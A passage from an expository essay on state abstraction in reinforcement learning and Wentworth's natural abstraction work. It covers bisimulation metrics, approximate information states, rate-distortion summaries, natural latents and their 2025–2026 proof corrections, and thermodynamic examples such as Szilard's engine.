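The bounds for similar models also count some damage more than once. Suppose that, at each step, the small model's probabilities for the next block are off by at most d in total variation, meaning that the probability of any set of blocks is off by at most d. One can then picture the real process and the model moving together, and separating with probability at most d at each step. If their rewards agree until they separate, and differ by at most 1 per step afterwards, the model's error about a policy's value is at most

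1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

The usual calculation charges for a new separation at every step and gives γd/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the usual figure is 9 and the formula above gives 4.74. At d = 0.5 the figures are 45 and 8.2, and only the second is below the maximum of 10. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) deals with how tight such bounds can be. (The simulation lemma is the standard result that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values.)

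Another difficulty is that the agent rarely knows ε. It would normally have to solve the problem before it could compare optimal Q-values, and it would need the transition probabilities to compare models, just as it would when checking for exact equality.

Estimating those probabilities is harder for an agent that sees only the summary. Suppose the robot sees only that it is Away, and presses Go ten times without success. A single empty battery could have caused all ten failures, so they are not independent tests of Go. In *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) show that this dependence invalidates the usual guarantees for agents that learn a model from experience. They restore the guarantees with inequalities that allow each outcome to depend on earlier ones. Their agent gets close to optimal in a reasonable number of steps, but it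 must be given a summary that groups together only states already known to be similar.

The comparison with perfect planning can also make a summary look worse than it is. An agent with limited time may do better overall with a small model because it can plan much faster. Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, found this in several test problems, even when the summary lost information. Summaries also sometimes helped when the number of simulated runs was fixed, because the small model pools experience that the full model keeps separate.

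### Bisimulation metrics

A tolerance for rewards and one-step probabilities doesn't account for how different the next states are. A transition to the wrong block matters little if the right block is almost equally good. A bisimulation metric therefore gives every pair of states a distance that depends partly on the distances between the states they lead to.

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, define such a distance. Up to a change of scale, it is

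d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(s, t, a) }.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state probabilities for s and those for t. The probabilities for s can be pictured as goods in warehouses, one per state, and those for t as the amounts that shops in the same places have ordered. Moving goods from u to v costs the amount moved times d(u, v), and W is the total cost of the cheapest delivery plan.

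The definition of d is circular because it uses the distances d as the delivery costs. Ferns and colleagues start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring that error below 1% of the largest possible distance.

Two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and for any two states

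|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

This holds because moving probability from u to v changes the expected future value by at most the amount moved times d(u, v), so the total change is at most the smallest sum of these products over all transport plans.

With the heavier red paint, a red robot and a blue one that are both Away and charged are 0.00099 apart in the metric, but their optimal values differ by only about 0.00011. The distance is about nine times the difference in value because the metric, like bisimulation, takes bad actions into account. A robot that always presses Charge never gets home, so Home and Away are at the maximum distance of 10, although a charged robot that is Away and acts well is only 1.1 worse off than one at Home.

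Ferns and colleagues make a summary by picking seed states and grouping each remaining state with a seed within ε of it. If distances are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the optimal value of a cluster in the small model differs from that of any state in it by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², or 200ε at γ = 0.9. They also give a tighter bound that uses the average distance within a cluster. Abel and colleagues point out that both bounds concern how well the small model predicts values, not how much an agent loses by following the small model's policy.

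A simpler version of the metric replaces W with total variation between the exact bisimulation blocks. On a grid of 25 cells, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. But total variation depends only on how much probability has to move, not on how far. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) notes that two certain outcomes are therefore always at distance 1 unless they are identical. On the grid with γ = 0.9, the total variation version went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance increased, while the Wasserstein version merged states more gradually.

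The time needed to compute the Wasserstein version grows at least with the fourth power of the number of states, because each round solves a delivery problem for every action and every pair of states. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) contrasts this with finding the optimal values directly, which takes a single optimisation problem with one variable per state. So for one problem with a known model, measuring how similar the states are can take more work than solving the problem.

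### Approximate information states

When the state is hidden, the agent has to summarize its history of actions and observations. In *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, Jayakumar Subramanian and colleagues give a test for such a summary. Let z be the summary of history h. It is an approximate information state if, for every history and action,

- the expected reward predicted from z is within ε of the one predicted from h
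- the probabilities for the next summary predicted from z are within δ of those predicted from h.

The loss from planning on z is then at most

2(ε + γLδ) / (1 − γ).

L is the most the small model's value can change per unit of the distance used for δ. For total variation, L is the gap between the highest and lowest values.

Suppose the robot that can't see its battery estimates the probability that the battery is charged to within 0.05. It always knows its reward, so ε = 0. Its prediction of whether Go will work is off by at most δ = 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045. The robot can always charge, so no value is below 8.01. This makes L = 1.99 and gives a bound of 1.6, whereas L = 10 would give a bound of 8.1. In fact the robot chooses the wrong button only when the two are almost equally good, and each such mistake reduces the value by at most about 0.08.

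The test applies to any summary the agent can update, such as the last few observations or a learned memory, and the agent doesn't need to know what the hidden states are. But ε and δ must hold for every possible history, and nobody can check that by observing a finite number of histories.

### Finding the smallest approximate summary

Allowing a tolerance makes the smallest summary harder to find. Refinement under exact equality leads to a unique coarsest grouping, and it is fast if the states can be listed. With a tolerance, the result can depend on where the grouping starts. Suppose there is one action, its Q-values in four states are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and the tolerance ε is 0.5. Grouping the middle two states first leaves each of the others on its own, giving three blocks. Pairing the lowest two and the highest two gives only two blocks.

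With one action, an agent can avoid this by sorting the states and always starting from the lowest. With many actions, finding the fewest blocks is as hard as scheduling exams in the fewest slots so that no student has two at once. Each exam becomes a state, and each pair of exams with a student in common becomes an action. That action gives a reward of 0 in one of the pair's two states, 1 in the other and ½ everywhere else, and then the decision problem ends. With ε = ½, two states can share a block unless their exams clash, so the fewest blocks equals the fewest exam slots.

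The scheduling problem is graph colouring, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a number of slots close to the smallest. The construction applies to both similar Q-values and similar models because the states differ only in their rewards. In 2003, Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour proved that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard even when every state is listed.

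A summary can save effort without being the smallest possible, and a greedy grouping still satisfies the bounds. Ferns and colleagues left open the related question of how to find the best approximation with a given number of states.

### Bits kept and value lost

The number of blocks is a crude measure of size, because a block that the agent almost never visits counts as much as one it visits constantly. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing signals, measures size in bits of information instead. It gives the fewest bits a summary Z must keep about the state X if the average damage, called the distortion, is to stay within a limit D:

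R(D) = min I(X; Z), over all summaries whose average distortion is at most D.

I(X; Z) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that Z reveals about X. For an agent, the natural measure of distortion is lost value.

The two-coin example with both bets available shows the trade-off.

| Summary | Bits kept | Average winnings | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
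| Whether there was a head | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| How the first coin landed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Number of heads | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| First coin heads, only the second coin heads, or no heads | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

A random mixture of summaries can match the loss from keeping only the number of heads, while using fewer bits. If the agent gets the last summary half the time and "whether there was a head" the other half, and knows which it got, it keeps about 1.16 bits on average and loses 0.125. So the best summary for a given number of bits may be partly random.

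In *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2019) wanted summaries to make decisions faster, preserve the quality of solutions, and be easy to construct. He wrote that no existing theory met all three aims. He used rate-distortion theory to study how much performance an agent loses as it compresses the state.

### Refining a summary during planning

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, June 2026) proposes a rule for how detailed a summary should be at each stage of solving a problem. Rosas compares this to infants learning to walk, who seem to start with a coarse version of the problem, such as staying upright, and refine it when practice stops helping.

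His summaries compress actions as well as states. In walking, for example, the abstract action "move the free leg forward" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. MDP homomorphisms also match actions like this, but they assign each state and action to exactly one abstract state and action. In a soft state-action abstraction, the assignment is random. An encoder gives each state a probability of belonging to each abstract state, and does the same for actions. A decoder picks low-level states and actions to represent the abstract ones. The small model's rewards and transitions are averages over the decoder's choices.

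To compare pairs of states and actions, Rosas uses a bisimulation distance:

d((s, a), (t, b)) = |r(s, a) − r(t, b)| + γ · W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that the two pairs lead to. The actions a and b can differ, so "right leg" in one state can match "left leg" in another.

His theorem concerns the values V̂ that a planner has reached so far on the small model, translated back to the low-level states:

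max over s of |V̂(s) − V∗(s)| ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error is the most that one more round of planning on the summary would change any value. To find the abstraction error, pass each state through the encoder and decoder, and measure the average distance between the original state and the states that come out, matching each action with its closest counterpart. The abstraction error is the largest such average. The proof has three steps:

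1. A Bellman update in the full problem brings any two sets of values closer by a factor of γ. So if one update would change V̂ by at most e, then V̂ is within e/(1 − γ) of V∗.
2. Now suppose the planner makes that update and passes the result through the encoder and decoder. This is a round of planning on the summary, so it changes V̂ by at most the learning error.
3. Passing the result through the encoder and decoder replaces each state's updated value with an average over the states that come out. The bisimulation distance limits this change to the abstraction error.

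The theorem requires V̂ to be a set of values for which the distance is valid, meaning that the updated values of any two pairs never differ by more than the distance between the pairs.

When γ = 0.9 and values lie between 0 and 10, the theorem's bound is informative only if the two errors add up to less than 1. An agent that chooses actions by looking one step ahead, using values that are off by e, can lose up to 2γe/(1 − γ), or 18e. Since e can be ten times the combined error, we can guarantee something about the agent's performance only if the combined error is below about 0.056.

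The rule for refining follows from the theorem. The planner starts with a coarse summary and refines it when the learning error falls to the size of the abstraction error. At that point the two errors contribute equally to the bound, so further planning on the same summary could at most halve it.

To get a series of finer summaries, Rosas minimises

bits about states + λ · bits about actions + β · average distortion.

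The planner refines the summary by raising β, which shifts the balance from compression towards accuracy. The weight λ sets the penalty for keeping information about actions, and it was 1 in all the experiments.

### Results on the test problems

The experiments use γ = 0.95 and give the planner the full model, including exact distances between all pairs of states and actions. They therefore test how far a problem can be compressed, but not whether compressing it would save an agent work. They also replace the worst-case abstraction error with an average over all pairs, which is easier to compute but gives a much weaker guarantee. With equal weight on every state, the worst error can be as large as the average times the number of states.

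Rosas used three standard problems. In Four Rooms, an agent walks through a grid of 104 cells to one of four goals. Taxi is the passenger problem described earlier, with 501 states. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. For each problem, the table gives the fraction of state-action pairs that remained at the first stage where the resulting policy was optimal.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Rosas's method | States kept | Actions kept |
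|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 | 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 | 0.357 |

Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of the environments. Rosas's method compressed mainly states in Four Rooms and both states and actions in DoorKey. In Taxi, where picking up and dropping off are useful in only a few places, it compressed mainly actions. The planner did almost as well as possible at an intermediate resolution in Four Rooms and DoorKey. In Taxi, the coarse summaries lost too much information and only fairly detailed ones worked, much as Abel and colleagues had found.

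Part of the advantage over homomorphisms may come from measuring size differently. The table gives the number of groups for the exact methods but an effective size for Rosas's method. The effective size is 2 to the power of the number of bits kept, and it is smaller than the number of groups when the groups are unequal. For example, if one group holds 97 of 100 pairs and three others hold one each, there are four groups but the effective size is only about 1.2.

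The last problem, SysAdmin, tests larger systems. A ring of N computers has 2ᴺ states, since each computer is either up or down. At each step the agent can reboot one computer or do nothing, and it earns the fraction of computers that are up, minus 0.25 if it reboots. A running computer stays up with probability 0.95, minus 0.15 for each neighbour that is down. Rosas tried rings of 2 to 7 computers and looked for the first summary whose policy earned at least 99% of the full model's return. As the ring grew, that summary kept a smaller fraction of the information about states and actions. The largest ring has only 128 states, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in systems too large to solve exactly.

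He also measured how much information these summaries kept. Averaged over the six ring sizes, they held 1.20 bits about how often each pattern of three neighbouring computers occurred, and 0.97 bits about how many computers were down. That 0.97 bits is less than half of what is needed to know the number exactly, even though the number determines the reward before any reboot penalty.

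## Finding a summary before the goal is known

All the tests so far require the designer to know what the agent wants. Wentworth proposes that physics instead provides summaries that will serve almost any goal about things far away from X.

He first tried to define a summary by the questions it can answer. In *What is Abstraction?*, the smallest summary of a gas keeps exactly the information needed to answer a given list of questions. But he noticed that any function of X meets this definition if someone picks the right questions. He suggested that some summaries are natural because many different questions require roughly the same information. For example, someone who knows a gas's temperature, volume and number of particles can predict its pressure and most other things that ordinary instruments measure.

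*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* proposes that the questions to ask are the ones about distant things. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the route within Los Angeles without knowing the route out of San Francisco. They only need to know which highway they will take between the cities and roughly when they will arrive. Distance can also mean time or the number of causal steps between two variables.

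The formal condition is the one behind Wentworth's claim about transistors. For any distant variables Y,

P(y | X) = P(y | f(X)).

### Two lamps seen from a distance

An invented example puts numbers on this. Two lamps stand side by side, and their brightness varies from day to day. Let S be their total brightness and D the difference between them. S and D vary independently, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. A light meter R metres away gives the reading

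Y = S + D/R + noise,

where the noise is also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. (Y already includes a correction for the dimming of light with distance.) For someone who knows the total, the reading provides

½ · log₂(1 + 1/(0.1 · R)²)

bits of information about the difference.

| Distance | Information about the difference | Chance of naming the brighter lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.3 bits | 97% |
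| 10 metres | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| 100 metres | 0.007 bits | 53% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.00007 bits | 50.3% |

At 100 metres, the total S is almost a complete summary. Anything there that responds to the light will behave nearly as if there were only one lamp, so an agent whose goal is about those things needs almost nothing but S.

Distance alone doesn't achieve this. Without noise, someone who knew the total could work out the difference exactly from a meter 1,000 metres away. Repeated readings can also make up for distance. Averaging 10,000 independent readings at 100 metres cuts the noise to 0.001, making them as informative about the difference as one reading at 1 metre. What counts as far away therefore depends on the observer's instruments.

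The condition also does not guarantee that f(X) is small. A document copied to a server on another continent arrives with every letter intact, so a summary that serves distant readers has to keep every letter.

### The Telephone Theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth compares the world to the children's game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose each person passes on a red or black card, always correctly, and a word, "yes" or "no", which they get wrong one time in ten. After one person, the word carries 0.53 bits of information about the original. After ten it carries 0.008 bits, and after twenty about 0.0001, while the card still carries one full bit.

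The theorem concerns a chain of variables M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The argument has three steps:

1. The information that Mₙ carries about M₀ can never increase as n grows, because each variable learns about M₀ only from the one before.
2. The information can't fall below zero either, so it must settle at some level.
3. Once it has settled, a further step loses nothing. What Mₙ implies about M₀ must then equal what Mₙ₊₁ implies about it, so some function of Mₙ always equals some function of Mₙ₊₁.

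Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In the game, the constraint is that each person's card has the same colour as the next person's. In an isolated box of gas, the constraint is that the total energy stays the same.

Wentworth's slogan for the result, "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost", is stronger than the argument supports. Suppose each person down the line mishears less often than the one before, with error rates of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on (1/(2k²) for k = 2, 3, 4, …). The chance that the word is still right then approaches ¾, not ½, and the information levels off at about 0.19 bits even though no step conserves it exactly.

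One reader also pointed out that the theorem describes what can be learned about one fixed thing, M₀, from very distant variables, but does not by itself show that a compact summary of M₀ will predict everything far away.

### Soares's criticism

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed this work after long discussions with Wentworth. He shared the hope behind it, which he illustrated with a box of gas. Someone who knows the initial conditions precisely enough, and has enough computing power, could predict the velocity of a single particle much later. Anyone who falls well short of that, whether a human or a superintelligence, can do no better than a standard probability distribution that depends only on the average energy. So even a superintelligence would have to use energy as a summary. Soares hoped that concepts like "tree" and "window" might be weaker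 versions of this kind of summary.

He thought the theorems did little to establish this. One of them concerns an infinite list of variables and a process that repeatedly picks one and redraws it at random, given all the others. The summary F keeps whatever this process never changes. Once F is known, anything else about the system (as long as it has finite entropy) becomes independent of variables far enough along the list. Soares objected that there are only finitely many windows, and found that the result gave no useful information about finite systems.

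For example, the heights of two siblings help to predict each other. But if a computer keeps redrawing each height given the other, nothing stays fixed, so F is empty.

Soares's other main objection concerned a generalized version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Roughly, if a fixed number of statistics can summarize any amount of data about an unknown quantity, as the number of heads does for coin tosses, the probabilities must have a particular simple form. Wentworth wanted to use this to explain why the world allows short summaries. Soares replied that the theorem assumes a short summary exists, which is what needs explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

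In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, and criticized the lack of theoretical support for several main claims. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism. He said his intuitions about physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied short summaries, and that they arguably don't in general.

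### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work, with David Lorell, deals with finite systems directly. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural for two observed parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
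- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂) for some functions g₁ and g₂.

For example, suppose someone tears a playing card in half so that either half identifies it, and puts each half in its own envelope with a freshly tossed coin. The identity of the card is a natural latent for the two envelopes. Either envelope reveals the card, and once the card is known, one envelope gives no further information about the other. Temperature is also a natural latent, at least approximately, for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium.

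Their main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The proof is short when there are two parts and no approximation. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so g₁(X₁) and g₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is known.

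A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates this with 2,000 rolls of a die. The die's bias is the smallest summary of everything in the first 1,000 rolls that is relevant to the second 1,000, and the most that someone could work out from each set separately.

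For an agent, X₁ might be the nearby state and X₂ the distant things it cares about. If a natural latent exists, it is a function of X₁ that satisfies Wentworth's condition for f. Any other summary of X₁ that satisfies the condition also mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain at least as much information as the natural latent. No smaller summary is therefore enough to predict X₂ in full.

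Wentworth and Lorell were mainly interested in translation between agents. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that mediates between the two variables. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if it is natural. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, and so does X₂, so Bob could be using either. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

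The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then Λ determines Λ′ to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In one worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the batches (ε₁ = 0). The majority result is nearly redundant, since one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

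This addresses Soares's complaint about infinite lists, but not his question of why short summaries exist. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires two parts that share some fact that can be learned with certainty from either one, and that are independent once that fact is known. The heights of two siblings have no exact natural latent, because one sibling's height doesn't determine any non-constant feature of the other's.

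The result can also depend on how someone divides the system. A die's bias is nearly redundant across two batches of 500 rolls but far from redundant across individual rolls, because a single roll reveals little about it.

### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

No finite number of rolls determines a die's exact bias, so Wentworth and Lorell also studied a looser kind of latent, which they call stochastic. Λ, X₁ and X₂ must each mediate between the other two, but the parts need not determine Λ. In August 2025 they published a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, at least approximately, a deterministic one exists too. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for in data, and researchers could then use the theorem to work out what to compute from them.

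Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof, and nobody could repair it. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof that he had produced with the help of AI models and checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The new proof shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic latent.

With a factor that large, a stochastic latent with an error of 0.001 bits guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with an error below 1.8 bits, which is too weak for most purposes. The faulty proof had given a factor of 9. Readers soon reported reducing the new factor to 698 and then 96, again with AI models, and extending the result to more than two parts. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2. The translation theorems in *Natural Latents* assume deterministic latents, so they do not depend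 on the faulty proof.

The translation theorems do assume that the two agents make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* explains that nearly identical predictions are not enough. For example, suppose a cable carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the cable works, and Bob is almost sure that it delivers random noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent for the two ends of the cable is the entire message, while Bob's is empty. (By everyday standards, of course, the two disagree completely about the cable.)

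### From predicting to acting

A summary that is enough for a distant observer may not be enough for an agent near X. Suppose the robot from earlier starts Away with a random colour and a battery that may be charged or empty. It charges if necessary, then presses Go until it gets home. A hundred steps later it is almost certainly at Home with a full battery, whatever charge it started with. Only its colour still carries information about the starting state, so the colour is the natural latent connecting the two states.

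The robot needs the opposite summary, and refinement finds it by dropping the colour and keeping the battery, because the robot has to know its charge to choose a button. The starting charge makes no difference a hundred steps later only because the robot checked it and acted on it. If the robot had pressed Go regardless, the charge would have determined where it ended up.

*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* notes that prediction and planning need different conditions. Planning depends on the effects of setting X to a particular value, so two settings with the same summary f(X) must have the same distant effects, even if someone also changes things far from X. A driver can decide to "get to the highway by noon" and work out the details later only if those details don't affect the rest of the trip.

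This condition still averages over everything near X. Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when they are in different positions. If the second switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of the first doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. Moving the first switch to a known position doesn't change the odds either. So if both switches count as near, a summary of the first one for people who see only the lamp can be empty. But an agent that wants the lamp on and can set the second switch needs to know the position of the first. That information raises its success rate from 50% to 100%.

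Fluid dynamics raises a similar problem. Engineers describe each small region of a fluid by a few averages, and Wentworth notes that this fails if someone pushes all the molecules in a region into one corner. He suggests a weaker condition, in which an intervention sets the low-level state at random from those that match the summary. This reasonably describes turning up a heater, but not an agent that can place molecules one at a time.

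Sometimes an agent doesn't need special equipment. One reader asked how Wentworth's account handles row hammer, an attack in which a program reads the same row of computer memory so often that charge leaks into neighbouring rows and changes their contents. The program issues only ordinary digital commands, but the result depends on physical details that the digital description leaves out.

Another reader of *What is Abstraction?* imagined an agent that wants as many DNA strings as possible whose MD5 hash (a scrambled number computed from the string) is prime. In most of the world, this property affects nothing. But if someone uses a detector for it to trigger something important, everyone nearby has reason to care about it. Wentworth accepted the point but thought it less important than it seemed, because few goals involve hashes, while writing DNA as a string of four letters is useful for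 a great many goals.

That is a reasonable reply about typical goals, but a designer can't rely on it if the agent can build detectors. In the lamp example, an agent can put a meter 1 metre away and send the reading by radio, so the difference between the lamps can affect things anywhere. A safe summary for such an agent has to keep everything that could be detected or changed by any instrument it has or might later build.

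### Two copies of one program

Wentworth extends his condition to several objects by requiring their low-level details to be independent given their summaries. An astronomer can then reason from one star's details to its summary, from that to a second star's summary, and from there to the second star's details. The result should match direct reasoning from details to details. It does for solar flares on distant stars, since flares on one don't help predict flares on the other. If the flares match one day by coincidence, the summaries are still valid, because they fail only if the details are systematically related.

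In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth himself illustrates this failure with two identical copies of a program. Even when both summaries are known, examining one copy reveals how the other works, just as one animal's genome contains information about the genome of another of its species. Wentworth's remedy is to draw the boundary around both copies and summarize them together.

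He tentatively suggested that this lost detail might matter because an agent may not know what its own program will output. In that case, the copies' shared structure is evidence that their outputs will match.

Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each with a 1% chance of failing because of an unknown bug. If their programs are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01%. If they run the same program and the bug always affects both, the probability is 1%. A summary that gives only each computer's failure rate is the same in both cases, although the passengers' safety depends on which case holds.

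Wentworth also raised a problem he did not solve. Two programs might compute the same function without sharing any structure, just as unrelated species can evolve similar organs. Summarizing the programs separately would lose no shared detail, yet their outputs would match.

### When different goals agree on a summary

Wentworth argues from physics that many goals will need the same summary. *Natural Abstraction*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, starts from the goals instead. In its model, an agent sees a state x and writes itself a message that can take only k values. It then chooses an action a using only the message, and receives utility U(x, a). The rule for writing messages is called the encoder, and the limit of k values is called the bottleneck. The analysis examines when agents with different utility functions would choose the same encoder.

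Without further assumptions, the best summaries for different utility functions need not agree at all. Any division of the states into k blocks is the best possible for some utility function, as long as there are at least k actions. Suppose each block is assigned a different action, and U(x, a) is 1 if a is the action assigned to the block that contains x, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows the block can always get 1. With any other division into k blocks, some block contains states that need different actions, so the agent sometimes gets 0.

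By Blackwell's theorem, one encoder is better than another for every utility function only if the other is a garbling of it. So no division into k blocks is better than a different division into k blocks for every goal.

Agents can agree when they all live in the same world and care only about outcomes in it. The following vault illustrates an abstract example from *Natural Abstraction*. Each day the vault displays a random suit (one of four) and a random number from 1 to 5. To get a prize, an agent chooses it and enters from memory either the suit on an old keypad, which works 99% of the time, or the number on a new keypad, which always works. A wrong entry gets nothing.

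With four possible messages, every agent that wants a prize should remember the suit, which lets it succeed 99% of the time. Remembering the number would work only 80% of the time, because two of the five numbers would have to share a message. With five messages, every agent should remember the number and succeed every time. The agents agree on the best summary at each memory size, but adding one message makes them all switch from the suit to the number, which is unrelated to it.

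In another example, the same division into 4 blocks is best for every utility function. From 5 to 13 blocks, the best division depends on the utility function, because each agent would use the extra blocks for its own favourite outcome. At 14 blocks, a single division is again best for all of them, because there are enough blocks to make every distinction that matters to any agent.

Utility functions rarely all agree on which encoder is best, so *Natural Abstraction* also considers which encoders are better under most of them. Counting the utility functions that favor each encoder can produce a cycle, as voting can, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Comparing averages avoids this. Suppose every way of reassigning the utilities among the outcomes is equally likely. If an agent using one encoder can bring about everything that another encoder allows, apart from a relabelling of the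 outcomes, then the first encoder does at least as well on average. The paper connects this result to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals pursue the same means. An encoder that makes more outcomes reachable is useful for most goals, as money is.

This is a weak form of agreement, and it doesn't test Wentworth's argument from physics, because the states in this model have no parts and nothing is near or far from anything else. The vault is a reason to doubt that humans and far more capable AI systems will automatically use the same concepts. One possible answer, which the analysis credits to Wentworth, is that an agent can use a summary without holding all of it in memory. For example, people can reason about the DNA that all oak trees share without knowing the sequence.

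### Whether minds converge in practice

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate two claims in Wentworth's programme. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds learn to use similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. Evidence that different minds use similar abstractions does not necessarily show that this mathematics describes them.

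Wentworth and Lorell offer several observations in favour of convergence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing it. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that humans recognize, and engineers can merge parts of different networks with some success.

Critiques such as *Abstractions are not Natural* dispute the hypothesis. One objection is that today's AI systems all learn from photographs, text and code that humans made, so their agreement may reflect the data more than the world. Comparing systems trained on data from very different scales or instruments, such as raw molecular measurements, would be a better test than comparing networks trained on much of the same internet data. Soares expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that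 the ones a mind used would depend on its architecture, training and objectives.

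## Testing again when the actions, the goal or the model changes

Every test so far takes the agent's actions, its goal and a model of the world as given. A summary that passes can fail when one of these changes. For example, the number of heads was no longer enough once the agent could also bet on the first coin. So any claim that a summary is enough has to specify the decision problem.

### A box with one molecule

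In 1929, the physicist Leo Szilard described an engine that runs on one bit of information. A box with walls at a fixed temperature T holds a single molecule of gas. Suppose the agent values only work, which here means lifting a weight. If it can only heat and cool the box, it has no use for the molecule's position.

Now suppose the agent can also slide a thin partition into the middle of the box. If it knows which half the molecule is in, it can proceed as follows:

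1. It slides in the partition, which can move like a piston.
2. It attaches the weight so that the weight rises as the partition moves away from the molecule.
3. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and pushes it to the far wall. Heat from the walls replaces the energy the molecule gives up.

One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As its volume grows from V/2 to V, the work it does is

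∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2.

At 300 K, or about 27 °C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting one gram by one centimetre would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ rounds.

Partial knowledge is worth less. If the agent is 90% sure which side the molecule is on, its best choice is to stop the partition when the likely side has 90% of the volume. It gains kT ln 1.8 if it was right and loses kT ln 5 if it was wrong, because it then has to squeeze the molecule into a tenth of the box. The average gain is 0.37 kT, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An agent with no idea where the molecule is gains nothing on average.

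The engine does not break the second law of thermodynamics. Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett later argued that erasing the bit from the agent's memory takes at least kT ln 2 of work, so an agent that has to reuse its memory gains no net work. An agent with spare blank memory can still turn the bit into work.

Temperature stopped being a good enough summary when the agent got a partition. This happened even though the gas and the agent's goal stayed the same, and even though temperature is, at least approximately, a natural latent for distant regions of a larger gas.

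### Two kinds of argon

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the same point about ordinary gases in his essay *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992). Removing a wall between two different gases increases the entropy, and the experimenter loses a chance to get work from the mixing. If the gas is the same on both sides, removing the wall changes nothing that matters. The paradox is that the increase in entropy stays the same however similar the two gases are, and vanishes only when they are identical.

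Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds that behave alike in every experiment anyone has tried. Then someone discovers whifnium, a material that dissolves one kind but not the other. A whifnium piston lets the first kind through but not the second, so the second can push the piston and do work.

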